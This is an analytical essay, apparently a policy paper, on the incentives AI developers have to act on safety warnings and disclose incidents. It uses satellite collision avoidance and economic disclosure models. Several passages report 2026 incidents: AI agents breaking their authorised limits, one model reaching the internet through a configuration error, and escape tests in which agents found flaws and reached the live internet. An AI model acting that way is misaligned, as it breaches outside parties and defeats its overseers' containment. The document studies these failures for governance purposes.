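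In one of the closest known passes, a Starlink satellite and a newly launched Chinese satellite came within about 200 metres of each other on 10 December 2025, according to a SpaceX vice president cited in Bug's *SpaceX-ov Starlink izbjegao je 300.000 sudara sa satelitima u 2025* (2026). SpaceX attributes three of its 22 failures to satellites from a Chinese launch on that date. Three weeks later, it announced that it would lower more than 4,000 satellites for safety. Chinese researchers say the near miss caused this decision. The timing fits, but SpaceX may have had the plan ready before December.

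Operators also disagree about what they told each other. SpaceX reported that a spacecraft owned by the Japanese company Astroscale had made an unannounced manoeuvre. Astroscale replied that it had given notice and followed Japanese guidelines, according to TechRider's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025* (2026). A shared, time-stamped record of every notice would settle most such disputes, and a neutral AI body could keep a similar record.

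In July 2026 the FCC voted unanimously to require satellite operators to share real-time tracking data, according to Scripps News' *Collisions in space are a growing concern*. Most of the industry supported the rules, but two senior members of the House Science Committee, one from each party, argued that Congress had never given the commission authority over space safety. The reported requirement covers data sharing, where voluntary cooperation had been weakest, and apparently leaves operators to decide whether to move their satellites.

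### Which conditions hold for AI

Outsiders can track a satellite without its owner's cooperation, but they can't observe a developer's closed tests. Satellite operators are least reliable about sharing their future plans, which outsiders can't observe, and most of what a neutral AI body needs to know is similarly hidden. The body would also struggle to check whether Birch had acted on a warning, whereas tracking data shows when a satellite changes course.

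The physics of orbits is well understood, but changes in air drag still make collision estimates inaccurate. One expert told Pultarova that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" as a result. Even so, operators have an accepted calculation and can set a threshold before a warning arrives. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI agents, so Birch could always argue that a warning did not apply to its system.

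The burden of responding to a warning varies more for AI developers than for satellite operators. A typical avoidance manoeuvre uses a little fuel, which shortens the satellite's life slightly, and Starlink satellites move automatically, without a manager's approval. Some AI warnings would be about as easy to act on, such as one about an open internet connection in a test. Others might require delaying a release by a month, and the Starlink record is not evidence that a company would do that for a forecast that is probably wrong.

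A collision also threatens the operator's own satellite, so an operator has good reason to move even if it doesn't care about the debris others would face. When an AI agent breaks its limits, the first victim is often an outside party, as in Anthropic's breaches, and the developer may not suffer any loss that would alert it to the incident.

Alder and Birch could both cut off their agents' mail without consulting each other, whereas two satellites that both move in response to the same warning can make a collision more likely. The two developers could also follow satellite operators in setting a threshold for action in advance. For example, Birch might decide months before a release that any credible warning about live mail will automatically switch its test agents to a sealed copy of the mail system. Its engineers could then debate whether the warning was right after the agents had been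 disconnected.

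## When would an AI developer act on a warning?

A developer that considers only its own costs will act on a warning when the loss it expects to avoid exceeds the cost of acting. Outsiders may bear most of the harm from an AI incident, so such a developer will ignore some warnings that society would want it to act on. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, mostly after incidents had happened. When Anthropic received an outside warning about a model it had just released, it disputed the warning and withdrew the model only after a government order.

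### The action threshold

Suppose a neutral body warns Birch that its new agent has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident if Birch releases it on schedule. A delay would cost Birch $30 million. An incident would cost Birch $200 million in repairs, lawsuits and lost customers, and would cost everyone else $1,800 million. (All these figures are invented.)

If p is the probability of the incident, L is the loss that the delay would avoid and c is the cost of the delay, then delaying pays when

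p × L > c, which means p > c / L.

Birch's threshold is 30 / 200, or 15%. Society's threshold is 30 / 2,000, or 1.5%, because it includes everyone's losses. At a risk of 5%, the delay would save society an expected $100 million but Birch only an expected $10 million, so Birch releases the agent on schedule even if it fully believes the forecast.

A more accurate forecast might not change this. In the earlier example, about 13% of the forecaster's 23 alarms were correct, which is still below Birch's threshold.

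The calculation assumes that the delay removes the whole risk. If it removes only half, both thresholds double, to 30% and 3%. At a risk of 5%, society should still want the delay if it removes at least 30% of the risk. If Birch changes nothing during the extra month, the delay only postpones the incident.

It also assumes that the delay costs society $30 million, the same amount it costs Birch. The cost to society could be lower, because some of Birch's lost sales would go to Alder, or higher, if customers had no good substitute for the agent.

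The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Birch's threshold | Does Birch act at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | No |
| Rivals take more customers, so the delay costs $60 million | 30% | No |
| A smaller precaution that costs $5 million removes the same risk | 2.5% | Yes |
| Birch must pay a quarter of outsiders' losses | 4.6% | Yes |
| Birch faces a $500 million fine if an incident follows an ignored warning | 4.3% | Yes |

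The neutral body has no control over fines or liability, but it can look for the least burdensome precaution that works and include it in the warning. Birch may refuse to delay a release but, like a satellite operator, accept a precaution that is easy to take, such as disconnecting its agent from live email.

### When one company's precautions depend on another's

Birch may also be exposed to failures at companies it does not control. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this problem using airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 entered the baggage system through another airline and was then transferred to Pan Am. An airline that screens every bag it checks in can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

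In the model, two identical firms each decide whether to pay for a precaution. A firm that doesn't take it has a 0.1 probability of having its own accident. A firm whose rival doesn't take it faces a 0.2 probability that a hazard will spread from the rival. Either event causes a loss of 1,000, which a firm can suffer only once. If the precaution costs 90, the expected costs for Alder, one of the two firms, are as follows:

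| | Birch protects | Birch does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Alder protects | 90 | 290 |
| Alder does not protect | 100 | 280 |

If Birch protects, Alder saves 10 by protecting too. If Birch doesn't, Alder still faces an expected loss of 200 from Birch even if it protects against its own accidents. Its expected cost is then 90 + 200 = 290 if it protects and 100 + (0.9 × 200) = 280 if it does nothing. The 200 is multiplied by 0.9 in the second case because a hazard from Birch adds no further loss if Alder has already had its own accident.

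Both "all protect" and "none protect" are therefore stable, since neither firm gains by changing its decision alone. Each firm pays 90 if both protect and 280 if neither does. Both outcomes are stable whenever the precaution costs between 80 and 100. Below 80, each firm protects regardless of what the other does. Between 100 and 280, both would be better off if both protected, but each would prefer to leave the expense to its rival. Encouragement alone won't work in that range, so the firms need a binding rule or some other incentive.

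The result depends heavily on what the 0.2 means. Kunreuther and Heal introduce it as the chance that a dangerous bag accepted by one airline moves on to the other, but their calculations use it as the overall chance of harm from an unprotected rival. If hazards reached Alder only after Birch had an accident, and then only a fifth of the time, the overall chance would be 0.02, and Alder would pay 90 for the precaution whatever Birch did. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for AI developers.

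A firm's incentive to take precautions also depends on how harm spreads. A bomb in a suitcase destroys one plane, so with five airlines the range in which both outcomes are stable hardly changes, at about 81 to 100. In a computer network, one infected machine can infect all the others. With five firms linked this way, a firm whose rivals are all unprotected will protect itself only if the precaution costs less than about 41. An agent that breaks into one company resembles the suitcase bomb, but a scandal that brings new rules for every developer is closer to the network infection. A careful developer benefits less from its own precautions if it expects a careless rival to cause such a scandal.

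This gives the neutral body a reason to tell developers who else has acted. In the example, a precaution is worth 80 to Alder when Birch is unprotected and 100 once Birch has protected itself. The body could therefore persuade the last of five developers to make a repair by reporting that the other four have made it, provided someone has checked that they have. Heal and Kunreuther later extended the model to firms that differ from each other and worked out when a change by some firms leads the others to follow.

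The same message can also have the opposite effect. Kunreuther and Heal point out that people have less reason to get vaccinated when everyone around them is immune. Similarly, if Alder persuades a shared testing firm to close a gap for all its clients, Birch has less reason to pay for its own check. The body needs to know which effect to expect before it publishes the count.

### When knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous

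Developers also compete to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its own s and otherwise ends in disaster.

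Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

If every team's capability is public and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Its expected payoff would then be roughly s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it stays behind. These are equal when s = Δ / e, so the leader can choose that level of safety without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.25, the leader takes only a quarter of full precautions and has a 75% chance of causing a disaster. If its lead is at least 1, it can be completely safe.

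The next table applies their formulas to two teams and gives the overall chance of disaster.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when cutting corners would win the race. In the first row, cutting safety by any amount raises a team's chance of winning too little to justify the risk. In the second row, publishing every team's capabilities is safer than letting each team know only its own, because some leaders discover that they are far ahead.

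A neutral body could accidentally give rivals this kind of knowledge. If it reports that an agent worked alone for four days and found a new software flaw, they learn something about how capable that agent is. The body could describe the faulty test and the agent's unauthorised action without publishing the agent's scores or the length of its task.

The model is weak evidence against sharing near misses, though. Armstrong and colleagues vary only what teams know about capabilities. They assume teams already know exactly how much risk each level of safety carries, so a warning would tell the teams nothing new. The teams also compete in a single race for one prize, whereas real developers release products repeatedly and can make agreements. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to their paper, finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can make a race less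 intense if the teams turn out to be far apart, or more intense if they are close.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development, where unsafe choices brought faster progress and more private risk. Falling behind led participants to make more unsafe choices. If companies behave the same way, the neutral body may have the most trouble persuading a developer that is behind to act on a warning. This evidence is only suggestive, because participants in a game don't have a company's shareholders or lawyers.

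### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The table separates the pressures behind five decisions that companies made in 2026.

| Decision | Company's own findings | Outside warning | Public pressure | Legal compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Pointed the other way | Amazon's report and calls from other companies | Little sign of it before the order | Export-control order |
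| OpenAI pauses some training (July and August) | Suspicious agents; early tests of Astra | Hugging Face's account of the breach | Strong | None known |
| Anthropic pauses some tests and training (July and August) | Breaches in its own records | OpenAI's disclosure; a British government test | Strong | None known |
| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | A model that reached the internet | None known | Strong | None known |
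| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Internal safety tests | None known | Strong | None known |

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners for defensive security work, but it had stronger safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the flaw to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. Both accounts rely partly on unnamed sources.

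Officials first spent hours on 12 June asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* reports that David Sacks, the presidential adviser, said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or remove the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company had received a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

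The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. The government had threatened criminal and civil penalties in its letter. A lawyer at the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", but Anthropic would have taken a large risk by keeping the models online to test this.

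Anthropic complied with the directive but did not accept the warning. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later tested this and found that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack.

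If Anthropic was right that an attacker could have used another model, the loss avoided by withdrawing Fable, L, would have been close to zero. Withdrawal would then not have justified its cost, even if a bypass were certain. The order did not change this estimate but added a penalty for inaction, so Anthropic's compliance is not evidence that it had come to believe the warning.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic was right, because the accounts conflict and each side had an obvious interest in its own. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government had overreacted. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the flaw as isolated.

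The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often. A repair was therefore possible within weeks. The published accounts don't show whether Anthropic would have made the repair without the order, since Sacks says it refused and Anthropic says it moved quickly.

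The case also doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a warning from a neutral body. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold cloud services to governments, and the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. The warning also concerned misuse by outsiders, and Anthropic might have worried more about an agent that breaks its limits.

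Afterwards Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale would leave less to argue about when a warning arrives. But the first criterion repeats the argument Anthropic made in June, so the draft might well have given Amazon's finding a low score.

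### The pauses after the summer's incidents

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually let the work resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

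OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not estimate what the delays cost. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. Outsiders cannot calculate the threshold at which OpenAI acted without knowing the cost of the delays and OpenAI's own estimates of the risk and the possible loss.

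OpenAI's second stated reason for slowing down was that early tests suggested Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release before it confirmed the "Critical" rating on 1 September. This is the closest example from 2026 of a developer acting on a forecast.

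But OpenAI made that forecast itself, against its own threshold, and also decided when to continue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) judged the remaining risk acceptable for release, partly because of a simulated test. An older model without its usual safeguards had pursued forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. A company may accept reassuring results from its own tests and still reject an outsider's warning.

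No law is known to have required the delay. A White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had forced Anthropic's models offline less than two months earlier, and had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI may have slowed down partly to avoid a similar order.

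Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability for several weeks and its own tests more briefly. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It was responding partly to breaches it had found only after OpenAI's disclosure, because its routine checks before release, as it later admitted, "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

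One of Anthropic's measures began months before the company knew of the breaches, so it could not have been a response to them. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April onwards, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

These pauses do not show whether either company would have stopped if the incidents had remained private. When they announced the pauses, both companies had embarrassing breaches in the news and were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. It is also unclear whether each knew that the other was pausing. If so, each could expect to lose less ground to its main rival, and the pauses would be weaker evidence that a developer will stop alone.

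The pauses also followed actual break-ins. In June, when stopping a hacking test would have cost much less, OpenAI's staff had let it continue after an alarm. The threshold may explain part of the difference, since a breach in the news makes another one seem more likely and more expensive. The people with the authority to stop the work may also not have understood the earlier alarms.

OpenAI's pause in September is better evidence of a company acting on its own findings. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape its closed environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying these agents found unknown software flaws, moved between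 systems and reached the live internet.

The escape tests gave OpenAI evidence that the danger was real. A developer usually lacks that evidence when it heeds a warning and nothing happens. OpenAI says it fixed the faults before it restarted. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. The September pause followed two months of bad publicity, so it can't show what OpenAI would do without public scrutiny.

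In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Giving up a planned release probably costs more than a two-week pause. The account suggests that OpenAI acted on its own tests before the product could harm customers, but it does not show how bad the results were, how much money was at stake or whether OpenAI feared the government's reaction.

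### Promises to slow down

A company could commit in advance to acting on warnings. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It weakened that promise in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Axios notes. It was concerned that one developer might pause for safety while others carried on. The developer that paused would be in a position similar to Alder's in the security model when Birch does not protect itself.

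The change removed a commitment that outsiders could have held Anthropic to and gave the company more discretion. Anthropic still paused some work that summer under the weaker promise. But it paused only selected training for several weeks, much less than it had originally promised, so it remains unclear whether it would go through with the larger pause.

After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours, according to Nolan.

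Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. The letter can't have prompted OpenAI's first restrictions if, as the company says, those came immediately after the breach, but it may have influenced how long the pauses lasted or how openly the companies discussed them. Signing also required very little of the companies. They asked for a mechanism that would also bind their rivals, so their support doesn't show that either would delay a release alone.

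Asking for joint action is still a sensible response to the problem that Kunreuther and Heal describe. A developer that is willing to take a precaution if its rivals do so needs some assurance that they will. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", and that companies had to use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place. A neutral body could confirm to Birch that Alder had stopped, if both companies let it see which training runs were active.

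## Why would a developer withhold or soften a report?

A developer may want to keep quiet about an incident because a candid account could help plaintiffs, regulators and rivals, and it can do so because outsiders can't tell whether it has anything to report. AI developers mostly don't meet the conditions that once gave economists good reasons to expect companies to disclose nearly everything anyway, though outside checks could restore some of those conditions.

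### Why silence ought to look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news, and that sellers would therefore disclose. Suppose every developer has a safety record between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best), with all values equally likely, and can prove it to customers for free. If only developers with records above 0.9 publish, customers will assume that a silent developer has the average record of the rest, 0.45. A developer with a record of 0.6 therefore looks better if it publishes. Once everyone above 0.45 has published, the average among the silent developers falls to about 0.23, so more of them want to publish. This continues until every developer except the very worst gains by publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that full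 disclosure is the only stable outcome under these assumptions.

The theory makes the strong assumptions that disclosure costs nothing and that everyone knows the company has the information (*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, 2026). If publishing has a fixed cost, c, measured on the same scale as the safety record, then developers with records below 2c stay silent. At a cost of 0.1 the worst fifth stay silent, and at 0.5 everyone does. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that a cost prevents full disclosure only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosing for at least some companies. A neutral body could therefore get more reports by lowering the cost of filing them.

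Unravelling also requires the company to be able to prove any true claim. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes how unravelling fails when a company can't prove that it has no further evidence. Alder can use its logs to prove that a near miss happened, but it would struggle to prove that it has had no others.

Finally, customers must respond to every small improvement in their beliefs about a developer's record. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines an audience with only a few responses available. Suppose a customer renews its contract with any developer whose expected record is at least 0.4. If all developers stay silent, the customer expects each to have a record of 0.5 and renews with all of them, so even a developer with a perfect record gains nothing by publishing.

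### How ignorance gives cover

Ronald Dye added in 1985 that a silent company may be hiding bad news or may have no news, and outsiders can't tell which. Jung and Kwon developed the argument in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), and companies in their model disclose only part of what they know.

Return to the developers with safety records between 0 and 1, and suppose each has a probability q of having no information about its own record. A developer that knows its record publishes it if it is above some cut-off, T. At the cut-off, publishing and silence must be equally attractive, so T must equal the average record that customers expect from a silent developer:

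T = [q × ½ + (1 − q) × T × T/2] / [q + (1 − q) × T]

The first term in the numerator covers developers that know nothing, whose records average ½. The second covers those hiding a record below T, whose records average T/2. The solution is

T = √q / (1 + √q).

When a quarter of developers don't know their own records (q = 0.25), the cut-off T is 0.5 / 1.5, or ⅓, so the third of informed developers with the worst records withhold them. These developers make up another quarter of the total (a third of the remaining 75%), so the two silent groups are the same size. Their records average ½ and ⅙, which makes ⅓ overall, the same as a developer at the cut-off would get by publishing.

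| Chance of having no information (q) | Records withheld by those who know them | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Worst 9% | 90% |
| 4% | Worst 17% | 80% |
| 25% | Worst 33% | 50% |
| 50% | Worst 41% | 29% |

Weak monitoring raises q, which makes it easier for developers to stay silent. If most developers can't tell what their agents are doing, Alder can hide a bad record by saying nothing, because outsiders may take it for one of the companies that really don't know. This protection depends on what outsiders believe q to be, so Alder could install excellent monitoring and still benefit if they think developers' monitoring is generally poor. A developer that advertises its monitoring gives up some of this protection. Anthropic, for example, could less easily claim ignorance after it announced that it had scanned hundreds of millions of transcripts.

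Outside monitoring reduces withholding even when it reveals nothing about the record itself. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999), companies withhold less as investors become more likely to learn whether a company has information. The safety-record example gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If q is 0.25 and outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out whether a silent developer knows its record, the withheld share falls from the worst 33% of records to the worst 23%, and it falls to zero if they always find out.

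These models are too pessimistic in one respect, because managers often do disclose bad news. Smith cites research that found more forecasts of bad news from companies than the models can explain. He suggests that the models leave out several motives, such as wanting a reputation for candour or fearing a lawsuit over late disclosure. Anthropic disclosed bad news in July 2026, although the victims of the incident had not complained. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and officials for years has more to lose from being found out than a model of a single sale implies.

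### A duty to report can discourage looking

Legislators could respond by making disclosure compulsory, but a company may then prefer not to learn about its products' risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. In the model, companies learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold unfavourable findings.

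The effect appears in the safety-record example too. With voluntary disclosure and q at 0.25, a developer that learns its record can expect customers to value it at 0.56 on average, since it publishes good results and hides bad ones. A developer that doesn't look gets 0.33. If a law forces every developer to publish what it knows, and all of them obey, customers will assume that a silent developer is merely ignorant and expect 0.5 from it. A developer that looks will also average 0.5, so it gains no reputation by looking. (It could still gain by finding and repairing faults, which the example leaves out.)

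Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, but they assume that each company makes a different product, so one company's findings don't affect another. That assumption fails when companies share a risk. If Alder hides the flaw in its testing firm's set-up, Birch's agents may run into it next, so silence does more harm than in their model.

One remedy is to require companies to look for problems as well as report them, but regulators know too little to specify everything worth looking for. For instance, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for anyone heavier. Similarly, a law requiring developers to monitor every agent's outgoing connections in closed tests would have caught Alder's message only if an undelivered email counted as a connection.

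### When a rival benefits from the report

So far this section has considered reports read by customers, but a warning scheme mainly helps other developers. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that spend on security and may share what they learn. Each firm's chance of a breach depends on its own spending and on the part of the other firm's spending that it hears about.

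Suppose Alder and Birch would each spend $100 million alone, and that a dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of spending. The table shows each developer's spending, calculated from the formulas, in millions of dollars.

| | Birch shares half | Birch shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Alder shares half | Alder 67, Birch 67 | Alder 100, Birch 50 |
| Alder shares nothing | Alder 50, Birch 100 | Alder 100, Birch 100 |

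Both developers have the same protection in every cell, so only their spending differs. If both share half, each saves $33 million. But if Alder stops sharing, Birch has to spend $100 million again, while Alder still learns from half of that and needs to spend only $50 million itself. Birch can do the same calculation, so both end up sharing nothing. Gordon and colleagues reach this result in their general model whenever firms can choose how much to share.

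They also found that sharing can make a firm less secure. In one numerical example, a firm that receives information from its partner cuts its own spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than it expects to lose. Outsiders who would be hurt by the breach get none of that saving, and the model does not include them.

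Free riding is probably a bigger problem for findings that take a lot of work than for simple reports. Once Alder has found its unsent message, an engineer can describe it in a few hours. Anthropic's repeated experiments on its old transcripts took far more work, and every other developer could read the results without doing any of it. A developer might reasonably report the event and leave a rival to work out the cause.

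Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, are more optimistic because their model includes customers. In it, two rivals first decide how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. Customers trust a company more when they know its rival shares such information with it. If Alder shares, Birch attracts more demand and can raise its price. Alder then faces less pressure to cut its own price, so it gains from sharing too.

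This effect is stronger when the products are close substitutes, so fiercer competition leads to more sharing in their model. Larger firms also share more, because a rise in demand is worth more to them. What Gal-Or and Ghose call leakage costs discourage sharing. News of a breach may get out and drive customers away, and the firm that shared the most suffers the most. No firm in the model shares everything, and none shares at all if sharing doesn't increase customers' trust.

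Frontier developers are large and sell similar products, so the model would predict a lot of sharing among them, but that prediction depends on customers noticing the sharing. Customers see almost nothing of the Frontier Model Forum's private channel, so they can hardly trust Birch more because Alder reported a failure there. A neutral body could build some of that trust by publishing which developers take part and how promptly they report, without revealing what they said. Customers who hear about near misses might instead buy less from both companies, and neither model shows which reaction is more likely.

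Leaks from organisations that collect reports happen. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in January 2003 a software company called NGSS accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, of passing its reports to third parties that included potential competitors. NGSS stopped working with CERT. Separately, someone intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details on a public mailing list.

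### Lawsuits, regulators and customers

McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, expected companies and governments to build a shared record, but after eight years this has not happened as he had hoped. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he says companies do not contribute mainly because of product liability. To win damages, a plaintiff has to establish a harm, and an incident record describes one in writing. The plaintiff's lawyers may be able to obtain that record through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. McGregor points to a trial in March 2026 in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome.

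Many companies instead keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm. His account is based on long experience and many conversations, but he gives no figures. The verdict shows that the legal danger has grown, but not how many reports that danger has suppressed. Still, a neutral body might learn more by asking Alder for closed bug reports than by asking for incidents.

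McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This would help Alder repair its own agent. Birch would benefit much less, because a requirement to check outgoing mail leaves out the account of the incident that would persuade another company's engineers to adopt it.

Liability should deter near-miss reports less than incident reports, because nobody can claim damages for a demand that never arrived. But if a later message reaches a business and causes a loss, the earlier report would be good evidence that Alder knew about the fault. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) therefore wanted safe harbours, and warned that companies without such protection may have strong reasons to suppress information.

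Regulators deter reports in a similar way, and a legal duty to report does not remove the temptation to stay silent. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that companies weigh the pros and cons of disclosing even when the law requires it and penalises those caught withholding. If Alder believes that California has a 10% chance of discovering a reportable incident it has hidden, its expected fine is at most $100,000, because the state's maximum is $1 million. Losing one contract could easily cost more. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will limit what they share voluntarily if taking part can trigger a duty to report.

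Evidence that customers and investors punish companies for bad news comes mainly from older computer breaches. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* mentions companies' fear that sales or share prices will fall after they admit an attack. Gordon and colleagues cite research finding that some breaches measurably reduced companies' market value. Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the retailer Egghead.com's bankruptcy partly to the customer trust it lost after hackers attacked it in 2000. An attacker was to blame in all of these cases. Customers may judge a developer more harshly when its own AI agent did the damage, or may not care if the victim was somebody else.

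### Share offerings and trade secrets

A company about to sell shares has reasons both to hide bad news and to publish it. In the model in *Voluntary Disclosure and Informed Trading*, disclosure reassures investors who fear that others know more than they do, but selective silence can raise the expected price. According to Hoefer's article, Anthropic had filed for a public offering by late October 2026, a few weeks after it disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. Anthropic may have wanted to publish bad news before the sale, since investors who discover it afterwards can sue. The timing fits this motive, but Anthropic was also under pressure from the White House and the press.

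Trade secrets are a more convincing reason to omit details than to say nothing. A full transcript may reveal how a developer trains its agents or which tools it has built. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement deals with this by letting members use what they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, evaluations or incident response. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read how a rival's agent works can't forget it when she returns to product work.

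Companies also use confidentiality to avoid precise answers. Smith cites a 2021 study of conference calls in which managers sometimes refused to answer questions about amounts, locations and times. Birch would need this kind of detail from Alder, such as when the agent wrote the message and which mail system it used. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to others than its exact numbers, and less sensitive. Alder could partly solve its problem in a similar way, by describing the sequence of events and leaving out its prompts.

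### Attackers and antitrust law

Some details in a report could help attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) draws on earlier work about software updates. Announcing an update lets an adversary work out the flaw, while the update protects only the users who install it. AI makes this worse by speeding up the adversary's work. A developer therefore has a good reason not to publish a flaw before it is fixed. It has a much weaker reason to withhold the flaw from a secure neutral body, and almost no reason to hide the bare fact that an agent broke its limits.

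In September 2026, two of the leading developers disagreed over antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Business Today reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver so that AI companies could coordinate on safety. Lehane thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could work together without one. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, he cites airlines as a precedent for companies helping each other on safety. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions, so Lehane's is the only published account of its request.

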